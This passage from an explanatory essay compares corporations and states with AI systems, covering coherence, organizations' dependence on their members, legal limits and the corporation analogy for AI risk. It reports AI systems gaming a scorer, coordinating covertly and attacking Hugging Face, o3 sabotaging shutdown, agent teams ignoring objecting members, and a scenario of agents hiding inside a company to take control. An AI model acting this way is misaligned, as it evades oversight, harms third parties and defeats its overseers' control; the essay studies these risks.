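In a reply below the first post, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for AI safety. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence". In the corrected version of their blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between error-incoherence and a model's intelligence as inconsistent. They also acknowledge that they can measure it only where there is a clear target, such as a correct answer, which limits what they can say about open-ended or hidden goals. They still think their results make it less likely that a model would consistently pursue a goal it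 wasn't trained to pursue.

The corrected measure is useful for thinking about organizations because it separates how consistent a system's errors are from how unified the system is. The East India Company's officers followed no common plan, yet their conquests repeatedly took the Company in the same direction, away from what its directors wanted. In the paper's terms, much of the Company's error was bias. An organization can therefore be badly divided and still fail consistently, which is the kind of failure that worries people about AI.

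### Google with ten employees

Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it is far more capable, according to a commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. The founders and their first few staff worked on one search engine. Google now also sells phones, rents out computing power and runs YouTube, and its parts sometimes get in each other's way. In 2016, it launched two new messaging apps, Allo and Duo, while it still offered an older one, Hangouts.

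The commenter suggested separating two meanings of coherence. Relative coherence is how well a system coordinates its parts compared with how well it could. Absolute coherence is how much it can coordinate in total. Google has probably lost relative coherence as it has grown, because it misses more chances to make its products work together. But it has gained a great deal of absolute coherence, since ten people couldn't run a worldwide network of data centres however well they cooperated.

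Absolute coherence matters more for power, since rivals have to deal with what an organization can do, even if better management would have let it do more. Where the incoherence occurs also matters. Duplicating its messaging apps did Google little harm, because they brought in little money. It has been much more consistent about search, which brings in most of its profit, and in 2022 it paid Apple about $20 billion to remain the default search engine in Apple's web browser.

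## What dependence on human members prevents

Google could not have survived if its first ten employees had all resigned together. Losing ten people would barely affect it now, but it still needs most of its staff, and this gives them some say in what it does. In 2018 thousands of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire. But other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

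An organization depends on people to work, pay, fight and obey, which gives those people power over it. Members may be the ones who want it to grow, but they can refuse an order, leave, leak documents, strike or rebel. Few will knowingly help with a plan that would kill them. Omohundro's chess robot doesn't face this limit because it doesn't have to persuade anyone else to do its work.

### What people got for being needed

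*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and markets serve people fairly well largely because neither can run without them. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think the need for human work may matter more, and that we overlook it because every society so far has depended on it.

A state needs workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and each group has gained something in return. A government that depends on taxes has a reason to keep people productive and to give them enough say in government that most pay willingly. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting men too young to vote and sending them to Vietnam. Officials got secure jobs and some freedom to decide how strictly to apply a rule in each case. South Korea and Taiwan invested in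 schools while they were still autocracies, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped both become democracies two generations later.

Schooling wasn't always a concession, though. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan on public education, but she argued in 2022 that after rebellions, governments often expanded primary schools to teach children to obey.

Firms need workers and customers. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent of GDP. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply your coffee because they want wages, and you pay for it with the wages you earn. Workers gain most when they can easily leave. In 1913 so many men quit Ford's car factory that the company had to replace its workforce more than three times. In January 1914, Henry Ford roughly doubled workers' pay to five dollars a day.

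### When soldiers change sides

The best evidence that this hold is real comes from attempts to bring down governments. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared major violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the count to 2019, for campaigns to remove a national leader or win territorial independence. A campaign counts as a success if it achieves its goal within a year of its peak.

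| Period | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Violent campaigns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| 2010–2019 | under 34% | 8% |

Nonviolent campaigns tend to be larger than violent ones, and they make it easier for a government's own people to change sides. A policeman who deserts to an armed group is in danger from both sides, but one who refuses to shoot at unarmed demonstrators has much less to fear from them. In Serbia in 2000, the security forces refused an order to shoot at demonstrators, and Slobodan Milošević fell from power. Civilians matter too. White business owners in South Africa publicly supported the movement against apartheid after strikes and boycotts, and in Sudan in 2019 unions and professional associations stopped cooperating with the government.

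*How Popular Movements Achieve Regime Change*, by cmarmitage, reports that security forces defected in more than half of the successful campaigns in Chenoweth and Stephan's data, and that defection made success 46 times more likely. The second figure probably overstates the effect of defection, because soldiers also desert a government when they can see it is about to lose.

Campaigners may also choose peaceful methods where they already expect to win. Chenoweth reports that nonviolent campaigns still succeed more often than violent ones after allowing for the type of government, how repressive it is and how strong its army is. That makes the comparison more convincing, though campaigners may have judged their chances using information the researchers didn't have.

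Both kinds of campaign have become less successful. Mass movements demanding democracy, a narrower group, have done even worse, losing in about 90 percent of cases since 2010, according to Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab. Governments have learned to infiltrate and divide protest movements, but Chenoweth attributes the decline more to the movements themselves. Average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns fell from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent after 2010. Recent campaigns have also relied too much on demonstrations and too little on general strikes. This fits the idea that governments depend on people's cooperation, since strikes, unlike most marches, take away something the government needs.

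### States that live on oil

If rulers share power because they need taxpayers, those who don't need taxpayers should share less. Political scientists call a state that gets most of its revenue from abroad, usually from oil, a rentier state. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that among 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. Low taxes and generous spending seemed to weaken the demand for representation, and oil money paid for bigger security forces.

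Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo thought this comparison between countries was misleading. Saudi Arabia, for example, wasn't a democracy before it found oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed each country over time, some from as early as 1800, and found that countries didn't generally become less democratic as their income from oil and minerals rose.

Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder moves to democracy only in the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries from foreign companies. This makes sense, because much less of the money had reached the rulers before then. But it also means that the evidence that oil hinders democracy comes from a few decades and a group of countries with a lot else in common.

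In *Position*, a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI models, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) apply the comparison to governments that might one day live on AI revenue. They write that most citizens of rentier states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, where citizens pay no income tax and get free health care. But Saudis have no vote on who governs them. If AI revenue worked like oil revenue, people might live well, but only as long as their rulers chose to pay for it.

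Even an oil state needs people to pump the oil. When Iranian oil workers went on strike in late 1978, they cut off most of the country's exports. The shah fled in January 1979.

### Why so few people refuse

For decades, American tobacco companies publicly denied that smoking caused cancer, although their own researchers told them it did. Very few of their thousands of employees spoke out publicly. Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, secretly copied a large set of internal documents, which reached the newspapers in 1994. The leak did the industry a lot of damage, but it came forty years after the denials began. Customers had even less power to restrain the companies than employees did, because so many of them were addicted.

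Being needed doesn't protect people if an organization can force them to work. After the Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's population, landowners needed the surviving peasants more than before. Peasants in much of western Europe won higher wages and more freedom, but lords in much of eastern Europe eventually tied theirs to the land. The International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021.

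Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. But those people often obey even when they could refuse. In July 1942, a German police battalion of nearly 500 men received orders to round up the Jews of Józefów, a village in Poland, and shoot most of them. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning writes that the commander offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen men accepted. Others dropped out once the shooting started, but the battalion still killed about 1,500 people.

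People sometimes keep helping a system that is destroying them. Famine killed hundreds of thousands of North Koreans in the 1990s, and the government survived. Kulveit and colleagues argue that systems that failed to meet basic human needs have eventually collapsed, but the collapse can take longer than a lifetime.

Part of the explanation is that refusing alone is dangerous and usually achieves little. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model of this in 1978. Suppose each of 100 soldiers will refuse an order once a certain number of others have refused, with one soldier at each number from 0 to 99. The first soldier refuses on his own, the second follows him, the third follows both, and soon all 100 have refused. If the second soldier waits for two others instead of one, the first still refuses, but nobody follows him and the other 99 obey. Armies that are almost equally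 unhappy can therefore behave very differently.

A government can't easily tell whether its army would obey. cmarmitage cites the economist Timur Kuran's argument that frightened people hide their opinions, so a government can look stable until shortly before it falls. An organization's dependence on its members therefore makes some plans risky for those in charge, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop them.

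### If AI replaces the members

Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove this hold gradually, even if no AI tries to seize power. Like Hendrycks, they expect competition to push firms and states to hand decisions to AI. Many governments would also like officials who don't take bribes or build a following of their own. Each replacement makes sense to whoever orders it, so the process doesn't require a plan.

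A government that can tax the profits of AI companies needs productive citizens less. If it also has autonomous weapons, it doesn't have to worry about soldiers refusing to shoot, and automated surveillance could help it stop a protest before many people join. When AI systems write the laws and decide individual cases, there may be no official left to make an exception.

People who lose their wages have less to spend, so firms have less reason to make what those people want. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people remain comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy. In their worse outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

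Kulveit and colleagues argue that having governments tax the new wealth and share it out would not solve the problem, because citizens would then depend on the government for their income while the government would no longer depend on them for its own.

The Australian welfare scheme Robodebt is a modest precedent. From 2016, a computer program spread people's annual income evenly over the year, compared the result with their welfare payments and demanded money that many of them didn't owe. Staff had previously looked into about 20,000 such cases a year, but the new system could send that many letters in a week. The scheme stopped only after a legal challenge, and a royal commission later investigated it. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints long before the legal challenge.

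That is plausible, since somebody would have had to answer them all, but it's hard to test. The program was also a simple calculation, and people could have stopped it. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that the method was probably unlawful, but their superiors went ahead anyway.

### Would everyone lose power?

The blog post *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose their influence in this way but doubts that everyone would. If AI systems do all the work, the income goes to the people who own the companies, computers and land. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition might push these down to roughly the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. The people who run the leading states and AI companies would also still be in charge, with AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control.

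This argument assumes that the AI systems are aligned, meaning roughly that they do what their owners want. If they are, power will probably end up with a small number of people, according to the post. The post's guess is that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

The criticism seems right about the people at the top, at least for a while. It offers less comfort to everyone else, because if a ruler's soldiers and officials are all obedient machines, nobody below him can refuse his orders. The post itself calls the argument much more convincing as an account of how most people might lose their power.

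The post also describes how even the owners might lose control. Suppose about twenty companies compete to sell AI systems that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. Customers prefer systems that flatter them, and gradually come to accept AI systems spending some resources on their own aims. People who object use AI less and become poorer than those who don't object. According to the post, this version is more convincing than expected, though still less worrying than a deliberate seizure of power.

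In a discussion of the paper *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of its co-authors made the stronger claim that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, these representatives might not be able to solve problems that require people to cooperate. The co-author gave the example of an arms race between several small states. AI diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might find cleverer ways to make binding threats, which could leave the states no closer to an agreement. The co-author wasn't certain, and thought the outcome depended on whether cooperation gets easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together.

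Other critics expect people to fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include many feedback loops that worsen the problem but none that slow it. In their scenario, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, which would be unusual for such a large change. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* similarly argues that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond.

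In 2023, Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. They won because the studios still needed writers. Strikes and mass refusals work only while an organization needs the people who take part, so people who wait until AI has replaced them may have little leverage.

### Teams of AI agents

AI systems might take over this role from human members, because developers train many of them to refuse harmful requests. They would probably refuse in a different pattern from Granovetter's soldiers, who each have their own breaking point. Copies of one model are so alike that nearly all of them, or almost none, might refuse an order.

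In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents that behave well alone still do so in a team. They set up a consultancy, in which agents with different jobs emailed one another, and a software team, in which a manager assigned work to programmers. They gave these teams and a single agent the same 12 tasks, in which the most profitable answer was often harmful. One task was to work out how a regional bank could increase its profits, which a real American lender had done by discriminating against some of its borrowers.

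Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better on the business goals than a single agent but worse on ethics. For the consultancy, the ethics score measured how well a proposal followed principles published by Anthropic, which developed the model and employs most of the researchers. On a scale from 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average. Some of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, but it was still 2.27 points when the researchers left refusals out. Human raters also found the teams' proposals less ethical, without knowing which proposals came from teams.

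When some agents objected to a proposal, the others ignored them, stopped emailing them and finished the work without them. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, rarely considered the ethics of the whole plan. In the software team, agents approved one another's work without checking it properly, even when it conflicted with their own.

All of this happens in human organizations too. If an employee keeps objecting, her colleagues may stop inviting her to meetings. But she can take what she knows to a journalist, whereas these agents could only stop contributing, and the team could manage without them.

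The result didn't hold for every model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and in a task about treating hospital patients, but it was as large as before in a task about recommending news. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, and one of them had trouble following the instructions for working in a team. All the models date from 2025. The tasks also had little to do with power, since nobody tried to shut a team down or gave it a chance to take over anything. Still, the results suggest that agents that behave well alone can't be counted on to restrain a team.

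### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a much larger group of AI agents worked together without permission. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

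Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. They could already work out the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found them.

The agents had no single mind or central decision-maker. One of them coordinated much of the earlier work on fooling the scorer, but METR estimates that it handed out only about a tenth of the assignments while it was active. Other agents subdivided its assignments or started their own projects. They also developed rules about who was responsible for a task and when to stop.

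The agents had much more in common than the departments of a ministry, though. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes most of the activity to one internal OpenAI model. The agents with impossible tasks also shared the objective of fooling the scorer. The incident is therefore better evidence about systems without a single mind than about systems without consistent goals.

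Human members usually want something in return for a sacrifice, but some of these agents risked failing their own tasks in experiments that gathered information for the rest. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was surprised by this. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the agents didn't free-ride, and that several volunteered for such experiments and then ended their own runs early. Ending a run may mean nothing to an agent, so it shouldn't be compared with a soldier's death. But an organization whose members accept such losses lacks one restraint that human organizations have.

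An excerpt in the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* shows that at least one agent recognized another agent's actions as malicious and refused to take part. The roughly 500 agents that stayed out of the attack can't all have refused, because METR found that the vast majority of those using the message board at its height had joined in.

The agents were trying to get a good score, and access to other people's computers looked like a way to do it, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. The incident doesn't show that they sought power or survival as ends in themselves. It also doesn't show that such a group could keep going without people, since the agents ran on computers that OpenAI supplied, and activity on the message board fell sharply within days as many of their runs ended.

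The investigation was also limited. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read over a thousand long transcripts. They looked mainly at a single week, although Greenblatt notes that OpenAI has described related activity before and after it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and a commenter on LessWrong criticized the company for imposing such restrictive terms.

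Cotra thinks the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating by AI systems known six months earlier to a full takeover. She fears that a future group of agents could hide inside an AI company, recruit newer and more capable models, and gradually gain control as the company handed over more of its work. One commenter doubted that the means of a takeover would exist so soon. Even in her scenario, the agents would need people to supply computers and electricity for some time, but those people could refuse only if they knew what the agents were doing.

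## What law, owners and rivals prevent

Even if everyone inside a company goes along with its plans, outsiders can stop it. Courts can fine it or break it up, shareholders can replace its managers, and competitors can take its customers. A company needs permission to exist from a government that has police and soldiers, and it usually competes with others about as strong as itself. States don't need anyone's permission to exist, but they also have rivals.

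### How to punish a company

Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor of England, is supposed to have complained that a corporation has "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". Courts have had to find other ways to punish corporations.

A company's charter sets out what it may do, and courts can enforce it. In 1892 the Ohio Supreme Court found that Standard Oil of Ohio had broken its charter by handing control to a group of trustees in New York, and ordered it to leave their trust. The order had little effect on the business. New Jersey had recently allowed companies to own shares in other companies, and by 1899 a New Jersey company controlled the whole Standard Oil group. Most American charters now permit any lawful business, so they rarely restrain a company, though a charity must still stick to its stated purpose.

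Courts can also take a company's property. But the owners normally lose only what they invested, so courts can't collect more than the company has. Suppose a company with $40 million could save $10 million by dumping its waste in a river, with a one in ten chance of getting caught. Only a fine above $100 million would make dumping a bad bet, and the company couldn't pay that. A one in ten chance of losing all $40 million would cost it only $4 million on average, which is less than it would save by dumping.

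When a company can't pay its debts, creditors or a court take control of what is left, which may not be much. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, filed for bankruptcy in 2019 while facing thousands of lawsuits. Its owners, the Sackler family, had already taken about $11 billion out of the company. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a settlement that would have protected the family from further lawsuits without the agreement of everyone who might sue them.

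The harshest penalty is to end the company. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. The firm had to stop auditing public companies, and it collapsed. Most of its about 85,000 employees worldwide had nothing to do with Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

Most of these penalties work because particular people fear them. A fine reduces profits and so lowers the share price, and the chief executive may lose a bonus or her job as a result. If she expects to retire in three years, she has little to fear from a lawsuit that will take ten. The law therefore also punishes individuals. In 1961 a judge sentenced seven executives from General Electric, Westinghouse and other companies to 30 days in jail for fixing the prices of electrical equipment.

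Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree in a country where only Wal-Mart can be held liable. Punishing the company would do little good, because the employee could have chosen not to kill anyone, while the managers couldn't have known what he was planning.

But some penalties would work even if nobody feared them. A large fine leaves a company with less money for its next project, and dissolving a company stops it from acting at all.

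### Breaking up monopolies

In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order that split Standard Oil into 34 companies. Each shareholder received a stake in all of them, so at first the same people owned the supposed competitors. The shares rose, and John D. Rockefeller, the largest shareholder, became richer. The companies gradually became more independent of each other, but two of the biggest, by then called Exxon and Mobil, merged in 1999. Standard Oil's share of American refining had already fallen from about 90 percent to about 64 percent before the ruling, partly because new competitors had found oil in Texas.

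AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, agreed in 1982 to settle a government lawsuit by giving up its local telephone companies. They became seven independent regional firms in 1984. AT&T kept its long-distance business, but its share of that market fell from about 90 percent to less than half by the late 1990s, and calls became much cheaper. Then the regional firms began to merge. One of them, SBC, bought two of the others, then bought AT&T and took its name, and then bought a third regional firm. By the end of 2006, the new AT&T had combined four of the seven.

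American courts have recently been less willing to break companies up. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. In 2025 he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser or Android operating system (dpa-AFX, *Google Dodges DOJ Bid To Break Up Ad-Tech Business*, 2026). He ordered it to give competitors some of its data and search results instead. Koenig (2026), in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, reports that nearly a year after the final order, the judge was worried that preparations for sharing the data and results were still taking too long.

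He also let Google keep paying Apple and others to be the default search engine. The federal government and several states have appealed against this. The states argue that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google has appealed against the whole ruling.

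In a separate case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in 2025 that Google had illegal monopolies in both the software that websites use to sell advertising space and the exchange where buyers bid for it. Google had tied the two together. In September 2026 she refused to make it sell the exchange, calling structural remedies "neither realistic nor needed". National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* explains that a break-up requires stronger evidence than a finding that a company broke the law does. The government had to show a significant causal connection between Google's illegal conduct and its monopoly, and the judge thought it hadn't.

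Google must instead stop tying the two products together and offer its exchange's bids to competing software on equal terms. A monitor will have access to its documents, employees and source code for six years. An expert for the government's side estimated that dropping one of Google's pricing rules would cut the exchange's commission from 20 percent to about 16.6 percent.

A sale also faced practical objections, partly because Google's business was so large. Digiday's *Why Google's ad business escaped a breakup* reports that Brinkema had worried during the trial about the lack of a credible buyer, since an obvious candidate such as Microsoft would need its own antitrust review. Appeals could also have delayed a sale for years, while rules about Google's conduct could take effect within a year.

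The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, but in November 2025 a judge ruled that Meta wasn't a monopoly. Meta's lawyers have defended the ruling on appeal by pointing to competition from TikTok and YouTube (Koenig, 2026, *Meta Tells DC Circ. To Reject FTC Appeal*). TikTok hadn't launched when Meta bought the two companies. If the judge was right, a new competitor had limited Meta's power before the court decided the case.

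At the end of 2026, both the search case and the Meta case were still open. Perlman (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* that an appeals court will hear them in January 2027.

### What owners object to

Shareholders can act faster than courts. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment fund that owned about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil, argued that the company was spending too much on oil projects with poor returns and had no serious plan for a world that used less oil. Several of the largest shareholders agreed, and the fund's candidates won three of the twelve seats on the board.

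But owners mostly object to expansion that loses money. They have little reason to complain about a profitable monopoly, and Google's shareholders were no doubt pleased that the company kept its advertising exchange. Meta's other shareholders couldn't do much even if they objected, because Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

### Writing the rules

Companies also help to write the laws that limit them. Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) examines federal energy legislation in 2007 and 2008 and energy companies' spending on lobbying. Kang estimates that this spending had only a very small effect on whether a policy became law, but earned the companies an average return of over 130 percent.

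Both findings can be true because so much money is at stake. Suppose a tax break would be worth $500 million to an oil company, and $400,000 of lobbying raises its chance of passing by 0.2 percentage points. Nobody in Congress would notice such a small change, but it is worth $1 million to the company on average, a return of 150 percent.

Kang's figures depend on her model of how companies decide what to spend, and they cover one industry over two years. They suggest that lobbying rarely gets companies the laws they want, partly because other companies lobby against them. But lobbying is such a good investment that companies have good reason to keep trying.

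### Limits on states

Nobody can make a powerful state obey the way a state can make a company obey, so the limits on its government have to come from its own voters and officials, or from other states.

In July 1974 the US Supreme Court ordered President Nixon to hand over tape recordings of his conversations. The court could not force him to comply, since it had no troops and he commanded the army. He obeyed because Congress was already moving to impeach him and the public would probably have turned against him if he had refused. He resigned about two weeks later. A constitutional state divides decisions among several institutions. Here one of them restrained another, which would have been harder if the American government had been more unified.

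Elections also work only if the loser leaves office. Yahya Jammeh, the president of the Gambia, lost an election in December 2016 and refused to step down. In January several West African countries sent in troops, and he went into exile. But the Gambia has one of the smallest armies in Africa, and these countries wouldn't have tried this against a major military power such as Russia.

The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Nicaragua never received compensation.

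A world authority able to enforce such a ruling would have to be stronger than the United States, China or Russia, and none of them would agree to create it. If they did, nothing could restrain the new authority. The main limit on powerful states is therefore other powerful states, which use threats, sanctions and alliances. This has stopped any of them from ruling the world, though many wars have still happened.

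### Who did it?

Few of the limits on companies apply directly to AI systems. An AI system has no charter and owns nothing that a court could seize, and punishment may not deter it. Courts can punish the people who built or used it, which makes sense if they gave a harmful order or were careless. Punishing them works less well if they took reasonable care and couldn't have foreseen what the system did.

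It may also be hard to tell which AI system caused a harm. Arbel and colleagues imagine someone who asks an AI assistant to speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults AI systems from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his home has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and the rest deny responsibility.

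Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems of identity. Establishing "thin identity" means tracing an action to a human who may be responsible for it. Establishing "thick identity" means working out which programs share a set of goals and so count as one agent. They illustrate the second problem with identical twins. If one twin always takes the blame for the other's crimes, and the guilty twin doesn't care, punishment deters nobody. If each twin is equally happy when either of them succeeds, one can take the punishment while the other carries on, so a court would have to punish both.

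Shutting down an AI system raises the same difficulty. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when researchers told them that no other copy existed and that they would never run again. Some models apparently behave as if the survival of a copy matters, so ending one conversation may not count as a shutdown.

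### A company for AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. One or more identifiable people own it, but AI agents run it. It holds money and computing power in its own name, and anyone it harms can sue it.

The owner gives an AI manager a secret digital key, and the law treats anything signed with that key as the company's own act. The manager can give other agents narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100. Banks and suppliers check each permission against a public register. If something goes wrong, investigators can trace it to the company and its owner, and the company can't excuse itself by blaming a disobedient agent.

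The proposal makes instrumental convergence useful to humans. Omohundro's chess robot wants money because money helps it win at chess. This gives people leverage over it, because a court that takes its money makes it worse at chess, and an agent that can't pay for computing power can't run at all. The robot can be deterred without feeling fear, as long as it recognizes that it will win fewer games if it breaks the law and gets caught.

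Arbel and colleagues also expect the threat of losing resources to make each A-corp pursue one coherent set of goals. Suppose one agent holds the A-corp's key and wants to book its user a flight to Istanbul, and another agent asks for access so it can send him to Copenhagen. The first agent might let the second compare taxi prices, but it won't let it buy the tickets. Companies whose managers share their keys carelessly will lose money and close.

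This seems too optimistic. Ordinary companies have faced similar pressures for centuries, and many still have parts that work against each other. Critics of instrumental convergence take comfort in the possibility that AI systems won't be unified enough to seek power. If the pressures did work, they would weaken that reassurance, because A-corps are meant to make groups of AI agents more unified and give them a legal way to get rich.

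Arbel and colleagues discuss the worry that an AI agent might behave well until it has enough power to stop. They answer that an A-corp's wealth would at least be visible and easy to confiscate, and that other A-corps would want to protect the legal order they profit from. That may be enough to deter fraud or theft. But an agent can weigh a fine against its expected gain, as the company that dumps its waste does, and a fine can't deter an agent that expects to gain far more than it owns or to end up beyond the reach of any court. The agents that attacked Hugging Face owned nothing and ran on OpenAI's computers, so they could not have paid a fine.

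The scheme would also need wide coverage, because someone who buys illegal goods doesn't want to know who is selling them. Arbel and colleagues therefore think governments will eventually have to require AI agents to register before doing business with the public, and require businesses to check that the agents are registered.

### Companies with no members

Current American law may already let a program run a company without any human owner. A limited liability company (LLC) lets its owners, called members, arrange its management almost however they like. Bayern (2016) argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* that a legally binding agreement can give effect to whatever an algorithm decides. Someone could set up an LLC as its only member, write an agreement requiring it to follow a program's decisions, and then resign. The program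 would then control a company that can own property and sign contracts.

Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days, so the argument depends partly on whether the founding agreement can override that rule. Bayern (2019) thought requiring a member would make little difference. He asked how a company with no members differs from one with thousands of members who can act only if they all agree. He added that if one state allows companies with no members, they will probably be able to operate in others, because states generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about how it is run.

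LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, warned that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where their advantage over human-run companies would be greatest. A human who runs a criminal business can go to prison, and his partners may give evidence against him. A program faces neither risk, and a company's legal identity can conceal that a program controls it. LoPucki thought regulation would be very hard because governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can easily move to a place with looser rules.

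In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a rule that would have made them report who ultimately owns them, which partly supports his view. Arbel and colleagues want a company with a named human owner on a public register, nearly the opposite of a memberless company. They think governments could control access to American customers and computing power to stop companies from escaping to jurisdictions with looser rules.

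Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies legal personality to AI, animals and the environment, and Utah passed a similar one in 2024. These laws may not stop Bayern's method, because the legal person would be the company, not the program that runs it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors or managers. But Wyoming and Tennessee already recognize some organizations governed by software, and a company formed in Wyoming can normally do business in Idaho.

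## If humanity has coped with organizations, why fear AI systems?

Employees, courts, owners and rivals have so far kept every corporation from taking over the world. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, turned this record into an objection to the usual argument that AI threatens human survival. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of extinction or a disaster just as permanent.)

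### Putting "corporation" for "AI system"

Katja Grace sets out the usual argument in three steps. People will build AI systems that pursue goals and are more capable than any human. Those goals will probably be bad for us, because it is hard to specify what humanity wants and easy to specify a goal that is useful for a while and then disastrous, such as maximizing a company's revenue. These systems will then take control of the future, either quickly or by gradually accumulating power and resources.

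She then replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, because that is how they make money. Nobody knows how to give them exactly humanity's goals, and they can do things that no individual can. The same three steps then imply that corporations will destroy humanity or take the future away from it. A few details don't carry over, such as those about how developers train AI models, but Grace doesn't think the argument depends on them.

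Corporations cause real problems, but few people expect them to end the world. The argument for fearing power-seeking AI systems also applies to corporations, so if its conclusion is false for them, the argument is either wrong or incomplete.

Anyone who still wants to use the argument about AI has to say what protects us from corporations. Corporations may be safe because they consist of people, who can rein them in, or because they aren't smart or coherent enough to be dangerous. Grace replies that anyone making the argument must then add this protection to it and give a reason to think AI systems will lack the protection. If Walmart is safe because it is incoherent, for example, they must show that an AI system will pursue goals more coherently than Walmart does, not just that it will pursue goals. Grace can imagine AI systems that plan and forecast to make Walmart profitable, much as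 a good employee would, without trying to seize the world's resources.

Grace guesses that enough of the gaps could turn out badly to make existential risk a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see why anyone would think catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

Putting corporations in a different category from AI systems does not resolve the problem. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith counts nations and corporations as human agents because humans are a central part of them, but he adds that this need not make them innocuous. Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, classed corporations as artificial agents that we already live with, using a textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators. Thermostats also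 meet that definition, so we can't use it to identify what is dangerous.

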